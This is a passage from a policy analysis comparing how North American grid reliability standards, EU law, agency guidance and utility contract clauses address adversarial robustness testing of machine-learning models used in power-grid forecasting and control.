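CIP-010 also requires a vulnerability assessment at least every 15 months, and a search for damaging inputs would fit naturally into it. The assessments now focus on problems such as open ports and weak access controls. The company already has to document the results and plan fixes for any problems, so adding a robustness test would not require a new procedure. But 15 months is too long for a model that changes monthly, so the company would still need to retest after important changes.

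The day it approved CIP-003-11, FERC (2026) also approved 11 standards revised to accommodate virtualisation, in which one physical computer runs several software-based computers, called virtual machines. The new CIP-010-5 no longer relies only on a fixed record of each system's configuration, because virtual machines can change often and move between servers. This change may suit a frequently retrained model better, but the standard is still meant to protect security controls, not the accuracy of forecasts. The revised standards take effect on 1 July 2028. ReliabilityFirst's *CMEP August 2026 Update Letter* (2026) notes that companies may adopt them early, and the first of three early adoption dates was 26 November 2026.

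The 11 standards also change how companies handle equipment that cannot meet a requirement. Companies must currently apply for an exception. NERC proposed letting them decide for themselves whether a system is incapable of meeting a requirement, and gave the example of a "black box" device with few settings. FERC accepted this but ordered NERC to set clear criteria, require companies to report each exception and use an alternative protection, and send FERC an annual summary. FERC was concerned that it would otherwise learn about exceptions only from audits.

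A robustness requirement would need a similar arrangement because some vendors sell models in sealed devices, and a utility cannot run white-box tests on them. The utility could instead limit what the device may do, report the exception, and ask the vendor for a more open model when the contract ends. Without FERC's conditions, a utility might buy sealed models to avoid the requirement.

### Data links, suppliers and monitoring

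CIP-012-2 has been in force since 1 July 2026. It requires companies to protect real-time data sent between control centres from being read, altered or cut off. For the forecaster, this covers readings that a neighbouring utility sends from its own control centre. It does not cover the weather feed, whose supplier is not a control centre, or readings sent from substations. The voltage controller uses measurements from its own site, so CIP-012 does not cover them.

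This leaves out weather data, the input that published attacks on load forecasting alter most often. In the earlier example with 25 weather stations, an attacker could change all 25 temperatures without touching any link that CIP-012 protects. The protection NERC wants for substation links would probably not cover weather data either.

CIP-013 requires companies to have a plan for managing supplier risks when they buy medium- and high-impact systems, including how vendors will report known vulnerabilities and how the company will check that software is genuine. The standard leaves contract wording to the companies. In *WEQ Cybersecurity*, Jang (2026) opened for comment a draft addendum meant to help them with it. The plan would cover the forecaster's vendor but probably not the weather supplier, because it supplies data and not part of the system. CIP-013 does not apply to the low-impact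 voltage controller.

A utility could use CIP-013 to learn more about robustness without waiting for a new rule. "Vulnerability" usually means a software flaw that lets an intruder in, but an attacker could also exploit a forecast that can shift by 5% when its inputs change by 1°F. A utility could state in its CIP-013 plan that vendors must report any such weakness they know of. It would also have to ask what tests vendors had done, because those that had never looked for such a weakness would have nothing to report.

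From 1 October 2028, CIP-015-1 will require companies to monitor traffic inside the networks of their most important systems, detect unusual activity and evaluate it. This should help against an intruder who breaks into the control centre and changes the forecaster's files, but it would help much less against false temperatures that arrive from the usual supplier at the usual time and in the usual format. The detector that Hoque and colleagues tested on message headers alone had the same weakness.

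### Rules on data quality

Two operating standards come closer to requiring checks that the data themselves are accurate. TOP-010 applies to the companies that operate transmission networks and keep supply and demand in balance, and IRO-018 applies to reliability coordinators, which oversee the grid across a wide area. Both have been in force since 2018. They require a company to set criteria for the quality of its real-time data, show operators when data are poor, and act on problems with whoever supplies the data. Typical criteria flag a reading that is outside its normal range or has not updated for some time.

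Transmission operators and reliability coordinators must do the same for the analysis behind their real-time assessments, which check whether the grid could survive a failure. For example, a company might check whether its state estimator has converged and how well the solution matches the measurements. The requirement covers the quality of the analysis regardless of method, so it should still apply if a neural network replaces the conventional estimator.

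Neither standard distinguishes between broken meters and attackers, and the company sets its own criteria. Range checks and residuals catch many faults, but research on false data injection shows that false readings that agree with each other can pass both. The standards probably also don't cover the weather forecast used by the load forecaster, since it concerns future conditions rather than the present state of the grid.

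Both standards also require a separate monitor that alerts operators if the software that produces their alarms has failed. This monitor would not detect an attack that misleads a learned anomaly detector, because the detector would still be running normally.

### How the standards compare with a testable requirement

The table compares the standards with the four parts of the example clause for the forecaster with 25 weather stations.

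| Standard | What could go wrong | Outcome checked | Pass mark | Evidence and repetition |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIP-002 | A system fails or someone misuses it | Possible harm within 15 minutes; size of the facility | Fixed rating criteria | Review at least every 15 months |
| CIP-005 and CIP-007 | An intruder gains access | Presence of security controls | The controls that the standards list | Records for auditors |
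| CIP-010 | A change or weakness undermines security | Effect on security controls | Security controls still work | Check at each change; assessment at least every 15 months |
| CIP-012 | Someone reads, alters or cuts off data between control centres | Protection of the links | Set in the company's plan | Records for auditors |
| CIP-013 | A supplier creates a risk | Whether the company followed its purchasing plan | Set in the company's plan | Review at least every 15 months |
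| CIP-015 | An intruder is active inside the network | Detection and evaluation of unusual traffic | Mostly set by the company | Monitoring records |
| TOP-010 and IRO-018 | Data or analysis are poor for any reason | Quality of data and analysis | Set by the company | Quality shown to operators in real time |

The strongest part of the standards is their system for evidence, which a robustness requirement could also use. Companies already keep records, review them at fixed intervals and show them to auditors. The standards are weakest in defining what an attacker can alter. CIP-012 identifies a set of data that someone might change, but none of the standards specifies how large a falsification a model must withstand.

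Most of the outcomes also concern whether a protection exists, not how wrong a model's output could become. That works for encryption, because a properly encrypted link protects any data about equally well. It works less well for forecasting models, because two models behind the same security controls can respond very differently to the same false temperature.

TOP-010 and IRO-018 allow companies to set stricter criteria than the usual ones. Under the current standards, a grid operator could treat a load forecast as suspect whenever it differs by more than 200 megawatts from a second forecast that uses a different weather supplier. But another operator could choose 2,000 megawatts, and an auditor would have little basis for objecting.

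### Low-impact and distribution systems

Even a complete set of robustness rules for high- and medium-impact systems would not cover most of the equipment. The share left uncovered is growing, partly because many small wind, solar and battery sites are replacing large power plants. NERC says that almost all new plants may allow remote access, often by outside companies not registered with NERC.

FERC approved CIP-003-11 because an attacker who compromised many low-impact sites together could do far more harm than by compromising any one of them. Learned models could make such an attack easier to coordinate. If one vendor sold the same learned voltage controller for 200 small substations, false readings that made one copy act wrongly would probably do the same to many of the others. CIP-002 rates each site mainly by its own importance, so all 200 could be low impact. A requirement could address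 this by adding up the equipment a single model controls, much as CIP-002-8 adds up the lines a control centre controls.

NERC's standards mostly do not cover local distribution networks. If the utility moved its voltage controller from the transmission substation to one of these networks, even CIP-003 would normally no longer apply, and any requirement would have to come from the state or the utility itself. NERC also lists electric vehicle chargers, large consumers, and companies that control many home batteries or solar panels as growing risks outside its mandatory security rules. The companies controlling home devices could clearly use learned models, because they have to predict and control thousands of small devices.

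NERC's 2026 alert on "computational loads" and its proposed criteria for registering them concern data centres as users of electricity, not the AI that grid operators use.

### What NERC's 2026 roadmap did with AI

NERC had told FERC that its January 2026 roadmap would consider AI and other new technologies. The first list of 34 risks included poisoned training data and gave the example of a model that adjusts several transformers back and forth until the grid becomes unstable and customers lose power. The hypothetical voltage controller could fail in this way.

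Attacks on AI tools stayed on the list when NERC cut it to 22 risks, and they rank low mainly because of their likelihood score of 2.25. NERC also scored each risk from 1 to 5 for impact and for the strength of existing protections. Attacks on AI tools got 3.33 for impact, the same as weak security at low-impact sites, which ranked 12th. Among risks with the same score for existing protections, the final figure works out to about 0.6 times likelihood times impact, which gives 4.5 for attacks on AI tools.

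Historical precedent and at least one other of the four threat factors behind the likelihood score depend on past attacks. The other factor gives a 1 to risks whose methods are "hypothetical or academic". A new kind of attack will therefore almost always look unlikely until someone carries it out, but the effect on the ranking is limited. If NERC had given attacks on AI tools a likelihood of 3.5, as it did for attacks through public telecommunications networks, the risk would have scored about 7.0 and ranked around 17th. NERC would still have had good reasons to deal with passwords and unencrypted links first.

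NERC scored existing protections against attacks on AI tools at 2.29 out of 5, compared with 3.14 for ransomware and other malicious software. On its scale, a 2 for the CIP standards means only partial or incidental overlap with a risk. The assessment therefore suggests that the standards and other current measures do fairly little about attacks on AI tools, though NERC considers the risk small.

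NERC's first list also included false phasor measurements that mislead a state estimator and trigger unnecessary automatic actions. This is a form of false data injection, which researchers have studied far more than the poisoning of grid models. NERC left this risk off its final list of 22. It says that the risks it dropped generally already had strong protections, had a low likelihood or impact, or seemed acceptable to the industry, but it does not say which reason applied to each. A high ranking for false phasor data might have led to controls that also protect learned models, since these often use the same measurements.

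None of NERC's recommendations is specific to AI. Its priorities include encrypted links and multi-factor authentication, which it wants to extend to low-impact systems. The most urgent task besides these is to speed up work on cloud services. Later, NERC wants to assess basic security across all systems and at smaller wind, solar and battery sites. It also lists risks to keep monitoring, including large consumers and vehicle chargers, but not AI.

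Some of these measures would still help protect the two models. Multi-factor authentication would make the voltage controller harder to reach, and encrypted links would protect the substation readings that a learned state estimator might use. Buchanan reports that the authentication team first met on 8 May 2026 and that a study of encryption began in June. NERC also plans guidance on how utilities should check vendors' security claims, which could easily include claims about robustness.

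### The cloud-services project

A vendor could run the forecaster in its own data centre and send the grid operator only the results. The current CIP standards suit this arrangement poorly because they apply to "programmable electronic devices" that a company can list and put behind a network boundary. Folkerth (2026), in *Project 2023-09 Risk Management for Third-Party Cloud Services*, explains that a cloud service may have no specific device to list. He is on the team drafting new standards for such services but is giving his own views. He says that some small companies already run power plants from cloud-based control centres, and that these centres are growing past the 1,500 megawatts at which medium-impact rules start to apply.

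The team spent the first eight months of 2025 trying to fit cloud services into the existing standards, but this required too many changes. It then began work on the separate 100-series that Morgan Lewis describes. A company would have to use the new series for any system with a cloud component and could choose to use it for other systems. Each standard would set objectives, and the company would write a security plan explaining how it meets those objectives.

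This design would suit a robustness requirement better than the present rules do. An objective could limit how far false inputs may move a forecast, the plan could specify which inputs the company thinks an attacker could change, and test results could serve as evidence. This flexibility would also let a company pass its own test by assuming an unrealistically weak attacker. The standard would therefore have to set a minimum attacker strength, such as control of all data from a single weather supplier.

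The project has not yet created any obligations. HSI's *NERC CIP 100 Series* (2026) reports that NERC sought comments on four draft standards from 8 July to 21 August 2026 and had adopted none of the series by August. In March, the team hoped to start a first vote in September. Some companies that commented on the team's earlier proposal asked for field trials before final approval. A trial that included a cloud-hosted load forecaster would be useful because it could show whether the company and its auditor agree on what evidence is enough.

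## What European law requires

Unlike the CIP standards, the European Parliament and Council's *Artificial Intelligence Act* (2024) explicitly covers attacks on learned models. But its rules on these attacks apply only to AI systems it classes as high-risk, which probably excludes most grid forecasting models.

The Act defines software as AI if it infers how to produce its outputs, for example by learning from data. Software that only follows rules written by people is excluded. A neural network that estimates the state of the grid would be an AI system, while the conventional estimator probably would not. A linear regression is harder to classify because it is simple but learns its weights from data.

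### When a grid model is high-risk

In electricity supply, an AI system is high-risk if it is intended to be used as a "safety component" in managing and operating that supply. The European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744*, known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, revised the definition of a safety component in July 2026. A component now qualifies if its purpose is to prevent or reduce risks to people's health and safety or to property, or if its failure would endanger them. Systems used solely for purposes such as efficiency, convenience or automation do not qualify unless their failure would endanger health and safety.

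The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) came out two months before the Omnibus and interpret the term narrowly. They ask whether the system directly protects the infrastructure from events that would injure people or damage property. A learned protective relay that disconnects a faulty line would almost certainly count. The European Commission's *Critical Infrastructure*, a page of its help desk for the Act, gives these examples for electricity:

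| Use of AI | High-risk? | Commission's reason |
|---|---|---|
| Forecasting demand to optimise the grid | No | Other systems handle the core safety functions |
| Forecasting grid imbalances, for instance every 15 minutes | No | No direct link to potential harm |
| Warning the control centre of a likely outage | No | One precaution among several, and the operator decides what to do |
| Detecting anomalies to support decisions on critical functions such as grid stability | Yes | None given |
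| Analysing anomalies to improve later operation | No | No direct safety function |
| Monitoring network traffic for intruders | No | Used solely for cybersecurity |
| Guarding a site with cameras, radar or drone controls | Yes | Directly protects the infrastructure |

The example of imbalance forecasts is the hardest to defend. The Commission excludes the forecaster even though it accepts that a faulty forecast could mislead dispatch, affect grid stability and disrupt the electricity supply. The definition covers systems whose failure would endanger people, and a power cut during a heat wave can kill. A utility could argue that reserves and relays normally prevent a bad forecast from hurting anyone. Given the Commission's exclusion, the five-minute load forecaster from the discussion of North American standards is probably outside the high-risk rules, though a court could disagree.

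The two anomaly examples are also hard to tell apart. They could reasonably be separated by whether operators use the alerts while running the grid or only study them afterwards. A learned detector of false data is hard to classify too, because the Commission excludes tools used solely for cybersecurity. A detector that reads only message headers would be excluded, but one that also finds broken meters and helps operators judge whether the grid is stable could well be covered.

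The draft says that human involvement does not affect whether a use is high-risk, but it excludes the outage warning partly because an operator decides how to respond. An assistant that recommends emergency actions would probably fall outside the rules for the same reason, even if the operator had only two minutes to check its advice. Splitting a system into parts is less likely to avoid the rules, because the Commission would assess connected AI systems together if they jointly shape a decision. A load forecaster that feeds an AI system for disconnecting customers in an emergency could be high-risk as part of the combination.

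Under the draft, companies should also consider whether a backup would prevent the damage a system could cause. The learned voltage controller at a small substation looks like a safety component because very high voltage can damage equipment, but a conventional relay that disconnects the equipment might take the controller out of the high-risk class. This is reasonable for accidental failures, but it works for attacks only if the relay does not depend on the same falsified readings as the controller.

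The Commission also limits the high-risk class to systems used by companies that a national government has designated as critical entities under a separate EU directive. McCann FitzGerald's *Critical Infrastructure Spotlight* points out that the same system falls outside the rules if a company without that designation uses it. Small utilities are presumably less likely to be designated, though they may also be the least able to test a model themselves.

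None of this is settled. The European Commission's *Draft Guidelines on the classification on high-risk AI* (2026) acknowledge that they are not binding and that only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively. According to Secure Privacy's *EU AI Act High-Risk Classification 2026*, the Commission has said it will adopt the final version by the end of 2026.

### What Article 15 asks for

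Article 15 is the part of the Act closest to an adversarial robustness requirement. It requires high-risk systems to have "an appropriate level of accuracy, robustness, and cybersecurity" throughout their lifecycle (artificialintelligenceact.eu, *Article 15*). It uses "robustness" mainly to mean withstanding accidental problems such as errors, faults and inconsistencies, and suggests backups as one way to achieve it.

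Article 15 covers attacks under cybersecurity. A high-risk system must resist outsiders' attempts to alter its use, outputs or performance by exploiting its vulnerabilities. "Where appropriate", it must include measures against poisoned training data, tampering with pre-trained components, and adversarial examples, the altered inputs used in evasion. A vendor that tests its model only with noisy and missing readings has therefore not addressed all of Article 15.

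Article 15 covers a wide range of attacks, regardless of who owns the data or the communication link. If a load forecaster were high-risk, false temperatures from a weather supplier would count as adversarial examples, even though CIP-012 does not cover the weather feed. But the article doesn't specify how strong an attacker the vendor must assume. The voltage controller's vendor could test for readings that are wrong by 1% or by 10%, and could assume that the attacker has a copy of the model or knows nothing about it.

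The outcome is also vague. Almost any attack changes a model's outputs a little, so a useful test would measure something physical, such as how far the voltage moves outside its limits or how often the controller needlessly adjusts the transformer.

Article 15 sets no standard more specific than "appropriate" and "as resilient as possible". Vendors must declare their system's accuracy and how they measured it, but a controller can be very accurate on normal data and still fail badly under attack. The Commission must encourage benchmarks for accuracy and robustness, but it is unclear whether these would include resistance to attacks, because Article 15 treats attacks as a matter of cybersecurity. Nolte, Rateike and Finck (2025), in *Robustness and Cybersecurity in the EU Artificial Intelligence Act*, also identify legal shortcomings in these provisions, which they say have received little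 attention.

The Act's requirements for evidence are better. Vendors must keep technical documentation and give the utility instructions that state the level of robustness and cybersecurity they tested. They must reassess a system after a substantial modification, but this does not include changes they planned for in the first assessment. That exemption could work well for a model that needs monthly retraining. The vendor could state in advance how much the worst-case error may change, and repeat the full assessment only if a retrained model exceeds that limit.

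### Who must comply, and who checks

Most of the obligations, including those in Article 15, fall on the provider, the company that develops the system and sells it or puts it into use under its own name. The deployer, here the utility, has lighter duties, such as following the provider's instructions and monitoring the system. A utility that builds its own high-risk model is both provider and deployer.

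A utility can also become the provider of a model it bought, for instance by substantially modifying a high-risk system or by giving an ordinary forecasting tool a safety function. The Omnibus then requires the original vendor to give the utility technical documentation and access for testing, and to disclose known limitations and ways the model can fail. But the vendor is exempt if it has clearly specified that nobody should turn its product into a high-risk system. Many vendors of forecasting tools will probably add such a statement, since doing so is easy.

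The provider of a high-risk system must also have a written agreement with companies that supply AI models, services or components for the system. The agreement must cover the information and technical access the provider needs. This requirement might extend to the supplier of a learned weather model. Since the Omnibus, breaking these rules on cooperation can lead to a fine.

The provider of a grid model listed as high-risk checks its own compliance, without involving a "notified body", the EU's term for an independent organisation authorised to assess products. Mishcon de Reya's *Article 43* reproduces this rule. The provider checks its quality management, technical documentation and development process, as set out in Mishcon de Reya's *Annex 6 Conformity Assessment Procedure Based on Internal Control*.

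Self-assessment is a weak way to establish adversarial robustness because the result depends heavily on how hard the tester looks for failures. A vendor could test only against random changes, which made Hoque and colleagues' detector look more robust than it was, and report a good result without lying. National authorities can investigate later, but they would need staff who can recognise a weak test.

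### The timetable and the missing standards

The high-risk rules were due to apply from 2 August 2026. The Omnibus, in force since 27 July, moved the date to 2 December 2027 for the uses that the Act lists directly, including electricity supply. For AI built into certain products that already need a safety assessment under other EU laws, the date is 2 August 2028.

The delay happened mainly because technical standards were late and national authorities weren't ready. Once the EU has published a harmonised standard in its Official Journal, a company that follows it is legally presumed to comply with the requirements the standard covers. In July 2026, Data Protection Report's *The EU AI Act* (2026) still described publishing these standards as work to be done during the extra time.

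The new dates apply whether or not the standards are ready. According to Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*, the Commission had proposed waiting until it could confirm that standards were available, but Parliament and the Council insisted on fixed dates. If the standards are late again, vendors will have to decide what "appropriate" means and defend their choice to the authorities.

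Even a finished standard may leave much of that choice to them. The same standards must cover recruitment software and medical devices as well as grids, so they are unlikely to specify a limit in volts or megawatts. They could still require vendors to state their threat model, search for the worst case with full knowledge of the system, and report the computing power they used. This would make results easier to compare even without a common pass mark.

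The rules exempt systems already on the market before December 2027 unless their design later changes significantly. According to the Omnibus, selling a single unit before the deadline exempts later units of the same type and model. A vendor that sold one voltage controller in November 2027 could therefore install the same design at 200 substations over the following years without meeting Article 15. It is unclear whether retraining a model counts as a design change. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 in any case, so it may matter whether a state-owned grid company counts as a public authority.

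### What the cybersecurity laws add

Three other EU laws could apply to models that the AI Act leaves out. NIS2, a 2022 directive on cybersecurity, covers most medium-sized and large electricity companies. It requires them to manage risks to their computer systems through measures such as access control, backups and checks on suppliers. Its definition of security includes the integrity of the data a system processes and of the services it provides. A utility could reasonably include a manipulated load forecast in its risk assessment, but NIS2 does not require it to measure how wrong the forecast could become.

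NIS2 also requires companies to report significant incidents, with a first warning within 24 hours. An attack on a forecasting model that caused serious disruption or financial loss would qualify, whether or not the model was high-risk AI. An attack that quietly lowered a forecast by 3% might not, even if the utility noticed.

The electricity network code on cybersecurity, a 2024 regulation, covers companies whose failure could disrupt power flows between countries. It sorts them by potential impact and provides for repeated risk assessments and common security controls, including controls on suppliers. A large transmission operator's load forecaster could fall under these controls even though the Commission excludes it from the high-risk class. But like the CIP standards, the code mainly protects the systems around a model.

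The Cyber Resilience Act sets security requirements for software and connected devices sold in the EU. Its main obligations start on 11 December 2027. Vendors must design their products securely and deal with vulnerabilities after sale. Vulnerabilities include any weakness that a cyber threat could exploit. This might cover a forecasting model's extreme sensitivity to a small change in temperature, a reading that is plausible but untested. The Act generally does not cover models that a utility builds for its own use.

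Under the Omnibus, a high-risk AI system that meets the Cyber Resilience Act's requirements counts as meeting Article 15's cybersecurity requirements, to the extent that the vendor's declaration of conformity covers them. Because Article 15 treats poisoning and adversarial examples as cybersecurity issues, this declaration could become the main evidence that a grid model resists attack. A declaration based only on encryption and software updates should not be enough to show this. The vendor would have to show separately that the system is accurate and copes with accidental faults.

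### Comparison with North America

NERC's standards and the AI Act rank the same models in almost opposite order. A five-minute load forecaster in a large control centre gets NERC's strictest protections but is probably not high-risk under the AI Act. The voltage controller at a small substation gets few protections from NERC, but the AI Act may require its vendor to guard against poisoning and evasion. Unlike the Commission, NERC ignores backups when it decides which systems to protect. That is safer when a backup relies on the same false data, but the Commission's approach avoids requiring tests of models that can do little harm. North America also has stronger checks, because outside auditors examine a utility's records, while European vendors of grid models assess themselves. But those auditors have no rule on adversarial examples to enforce, and neither system sets a maximum error that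 false inputs may cause.

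## What official guidance and utility contracts ask for

A utility can make a robustness test a condition of buying a model, even if no regulator requires one. Government agencies and standards bodies have published advice on what to demand from vendors, and much of it explicitly covers attacks on learned models. None of this advice sets a maximum error, and the template contract clauses that US utilities published in 2026 do not include an adversarial test.

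### The guidance from CISA and its partners

The December 2025 guidance from CISA and eight partner agencies is the only one of these documents written for AI in operational technology. It has four principles: understand AI and its risks, consider whether AI suits the task, set up governance and testing, and build in oversight and ways to fail safely. The second includes asking whether an established tool would work as well. The guidance mainly covers machine learning and language models, but CISA says operators may also apply it to traditional statistical models, which would include a linear regression forecaster.

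CISA recommends that operators test first on equipment set aside for tests, then on more realistic systems that include real hardware, and only then in live operation. For the hypothetical voltage controller, a utility could first simulate the whole substation and then connect a real controller to the simulation. This setup would suit adversarial testing because testers could feed the controller false readings without risking a transformer.

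CISA suggests drawing on MITRE ATLAS, a public catalogue of techniques for attacking AI systems, for threat models that include such attacks. It includes red teaming as one entry in an example about predicting equipment maintenance. CISA recommends that operators do it regularly but doesn't specify how strong the simulated attacker should be or what result would count as a failure.

Another example in the guidance has numerical targets only for ordinary performance. A fictional company wants a model that predicts generator failures 30 days ahead. The model succeeds if it cuts downtime by 25% and maintenance costs by 15%, and false alarms should be "rare". The example has no target for performance when someone falsifies the model's sensor readings. The only risk in the example is that the company replaces equipment too early, although an attacker would probably prefer the model to miss a failing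 generator.

CISA also advises operators to keep updating models with new operational data and to validate them in simulation before deploying them. A utility that followed all of this advice would have to repeat its robustness test often.

### What CISA says to demand from vendors

Vendors increasingly build AI into equipment, and CISA gives the example of models that predict grid frequency. A utility could buy equipment without knowing that it contains a model, so CISA advises utilities to negotiate contracts that require vendors to disclose their products' AI features and where they host the models. It also advises utilities to limit how vendors use operational data and to ask whether the product can work without a constant internet connection.

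CISA also recommends asking for a software bill of materials, a list of the components in a product. When a flaw is found in a common component, a utility can use the list to check which of its products contain it. The minimum contents are the same for AI as for other software, so a list can meet the minimum without identifying the model's training data. Even a complete list would not show how much false temperature data could change a forecast.

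The advice on notification is more useful for robustness. CISA wants vendors to report any sign that their AI can give improper advice or take inappropriate action, as well as ordinary software vulnerabilities. This would cover a forecasting model whose output changes too much in response to small temperature errors, but only if the vendor has looked for that problem. Reports under a CIP-013 plan have the same limitation.

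CISA also suggests that contracts specify when AI features can be turned off and leave that control with the operator. Turning them off is useful only if the product still works without them. A contract for the voltage controller should therefore specify what the device does after the utility disables the model, and the utility should test that mode too.

All of this is voluntary, according to the guidance. CISA also says that current international AI standards mostly suit office and business computing, and that standards designed for operational technology are lacking. The NSA (2025), a partner agency, lists six key recommendations from the guidance in a press release. They include testing and monitoring in general but not adversarial inputs or red teaming, which suggests that the agencies consider adversarial testing good practice but not a main priority.

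### NIST's framework and profiles

NIST's AI Risk Management Framework, published in 2023, is voluntary and applies to any industry. It divides risk management into four functions, called govern, map, measure and manage. Like Article 15 of the EU's AI Act, it separates accidental problems from attacks. It treats robustness, meaning that a system keeps performing well in varied conditions, as part of reliability, and covers adversarial examples and poisoning under security. Organisations should evaluate and document their systems' security, but they choose the tests and the acceptable results themselves.

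The taxonomy by Vassilev and colleagues, also from NIST, defines terms for describing a threat model. A utility can use them to specify a white-box evasion test instead of asking for "security testing", but the utility has to set the test's limits itself.

NIST is also developing two more specific documents, which it calls profiles. One, the *Cyber AI Profile*, concerns cybersecurity and AI in general. It covers uses such as balancing loads on power grids, according to Inside Privacy's *NIST Publishes Preliminary Draft of Cybersecurity Framework Profile for Artificial Intelligence*. The first draft, released in December 2025, drew more than 1,400 comments. NIST's *Discussion Essay* (2026) shows that staff were still discussing changes to the profile's contents in spring 2026.

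The other profile, for critical infrastructure, could become more useful to grid operators. *Concept Note* (Sheh and Stanley, 2026) says that it will emphasise "the heightened need for adversarial robustness in all lifecycle stages". It should also help operators explain their requirements to developers and suppliers, with practical, measurable steps.

One of their examples is a plant-monitoring system that is hardened against adversarial inputs and monitored for conditions outside the range in which it was verified. Similarly, a load forecaster that its vendor had verified for temperatures up to 38 °C could warn staff when the input reached 41 °C. Like the warnings from a Bayesian forecast, this would catch some crude attacks but not plausible false temperatures.

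The concept note contains no test methods or limits. The profile has to cover every kind of critical infrastructure, so it is more likely to explain how to choose a limit than to give one in megawatts. That would still help, because a utility could show a vendor that its request followed a recognised method.

### ETSI's standard

ETSI's *Baseline Cyber Security Requirements for AI Models and Systems* (2025) has firmer wording. ETSI, a European standards organisation, published it in April 2025 as a technical specification, TS 104 223, and adopted a revised version as a European Standard, EN 304 223, that December. The April version has 13 core principles, expanded into 72 detailed ones (ETSI, 2025). The standard is voluntary unless a law or contract requires it. It covers AI in general, so it does not fill the gap CISA identifies in standards for operational technology.

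The ETSI standard uses "shall" for requirements and "should" for recommendations. Developers and the organisations that deploy AI systems "shall" ensure that these systems can withstand adversarial attacks, unexpected inputs and failures. ETSI counts poisoning as an adversarial attack, so the requirement covers both training data and live inputs. Developers must also test a system before releasing it, and the deploying organisation must test it again before use.

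The standard recommends, but does not require, testing after a major update and using independent testers. The vendor of a forecasting model that retrains every month could therefore comply after testing only the first version. Like "appropriate" in the AI Act, "withstand" sets no limit on the error, so a utility that cites the standard in a contract should add a limit.

The standard assigns duties to "data custodians", which include any organisation that controls the integrity of data an AI system needs. Data custodians, developers and operators must check data and inputs as far as their access allows, and repeat the checks when a developer revises the model after feedback or continuous learning. A weather supplier would probably count as a data custodian, so these duties could cover the weather feed, which CIP-012 leaves out.

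Two other requirements address weaknesses that the attack studies exploited. A developer that lets customers query a model over a network must protect it against attacks through that connection, for example by limiting how often customers can query the model. This would slow an attacker trying to learn how the model responds. Developers must also tell the operator about threats they cannot resolve so the operator can plan for them, for instance by limiting what the model may do without approval.

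### What CIP-013 leaves to negotiation

The supplier plans that CIP-013 requires for medium- and high-impact systems must cover six matters:

- how vendors report security incidents
- how vendors and the utility coordinate their response
- how vendors report that an employee should no longer have access
- how vendors disclose known vulnerabilities
- how the utility verifies that software and patches are genuine
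- how both sides control remote access

All six would help to protect the hypothetical five-minute forecaster from intruders, but none deals with the forecasts it would produce from false data.

A plan also cannot bind a vendor. Los Angeles Department of Water and Power's *Supply Chain Cyber Security Risk Management Plan* (2024) is a published example, but the terms a vendor accepts depend on each negotiation. According to the guidance that accompanies CIP-013, failing to get a particular control into a contract does not by itself mean that a utility failed to carry out its plan. A utility could therefore ask for adversarial test results, buy the model after the vendor refused, and still comply.

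FERC (2025) proposed going further by requiring utilities to check whether the information they receive from vendors is complete and accurate. Utilities and others objected that auditors would not know what to accept as proof, that outside audits were expensive, and that utilities had little leverage over vendors. FERC dropped the requirement, although it agreed that relying on unchecked information from vendors is a security risk.

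Vendors' claims about robustness would raise the same problems, but a utility can check some of those claims without the vendor's help. If it can run a forecasting model on its own computers, it can alter the input temperatures and see how the forecast changes. It needs the vendor's cooperation for a white-box test, which is more likely to find the worst case.

Many commenters wanted a central place where utilities could share information about vendors, and FERC encouraged NERC to consider the idea. A shared adversarial test would work well for a voltage controller that a vendor sells in identical copies, but it would be less informative about a forecaster that the vendor trains separately on each utility's data.

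FERC ordered NERC to make utilities reassess suppliers' risks. NERC's *Project 2025-06 FAQ Document* (2026) explains the resulting proposal, CIP-013-4. A utility would have to repeat its assessment before deploying a product if the last one was more than 24 or 36 months old. It would also have to reassess products already in use, at intervals it chose. Unlike the AI Act, the proposal does not exempt older products, even those utilities bought before the first version of CIP-013 took effect.

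One assessment would cover every copy of a product, such as NERC's example of ten relays with the same hardware and firmware. This makes sense for conventional relays, but two learned controllers with identical firmware could behave differently if each had trained on data from its own substation. A utility that used these assessments to check robustness would need to treat each trained version of the model as a separate product.

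### Model contract clauses

NERC's *Supply Chain Procurement Language* (2025), a non-binding guideline, says that AI presents "unique issues with risk transfer and mitigation" but includes no clause for them. It refers utilities to model clauses by other organisations. One source of these clauses, the Energy Sector Control Systems Working Group's *Cybersecurity Procurement Language* (2014), received funding from the US Department of Energy. It came out four years before Chen and colleagues published their first attacks on power-system models, so it is of little use as a guide to such attacks.

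NERC also warns against purchases without a contract, such as those made by credit card in an emergency. Staff could easily buy a weather feed or chatbot subscription this way, and then no model clause would apply.

The most recent clauses come from the Edison Electric Institute (EEI), the trade association of US investor-owned utilities. EEI's *Model Procurement Contract Language Addressing Cybersecurity Supply Chain Risk* (2026) is the fourth version and the first to address AI. Representatives of EEI's member companies wrote it, so it roughly shows what buyers would ask for before vendors objected.

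The clauses require vendors to disclose known vulnerabilities before delivery and new ones within 30 days, provide a software bill of materials, and attest in writing that they have permanently fixed any backdoors they created. The AI section also requires vendors to list the AI they use, get the utility's consent, and keep the utility's data out of training unless the utility agrees in writing.

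There is no requirement for accuracy, adversarial test results or retesting after an update. AI tools that handle the utility's data are subject to "ongoing testing and monitoring as defined by Company", where "Company" means the utility. That wording would allow an adversarial test, but only if the utility defined one. The vendor must pay for claims that its AI infringes someone's intellectual property, but the AI section does not cover losses from a wrong forecast.

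The missing accuracy and liability terms may be weak evidence of what utilities ask for, because EEI designed the clauses to supplement a main contract, which may well contain an accuracy guarantee and general rules on damages. A requirement for adversarial testing would fit naturally among the security clauses, so its absence is better evidence that utilities don't routinely ask for such testing.

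### How the EEI clauses would apply to an attack

The clauses would work better against some kinds of attack than others. If someone altered a utility's demand records on the vendor's computers to poison a forecaster, the vendor would have to notify the utility immediately, because EEI's definition of a security incident includes unauthorised changes to the utility's information.

False temperatures from an outside weather supplier are harder to fit into EEI's definition of a vulnerability, which is a weakness that could lead to a security incident. Such an incident generally involves the utility's information or the security of the vendor's product or systems. A vendor that discovered that an error of 1°F could move the forecast by 5% could argue that it had nothing to disclose, because nobody would have to break into anything to exploit this sensitivity. CISA's advice on reporting improper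 outputs would cover this case, and a utility could add it to the contract in one sentence.

Another clause requires a vendor to pause its use of an AI system and inform the utility if the vendor discovers unauthorised access to the system or changes to its algorithms. This is sensible for a chatbot, but pausing a system that produces five-minute forecasts for dispatch could suddenly leave the utility without a forecast. The utility should therefore have a backup ready before it signs the contract.

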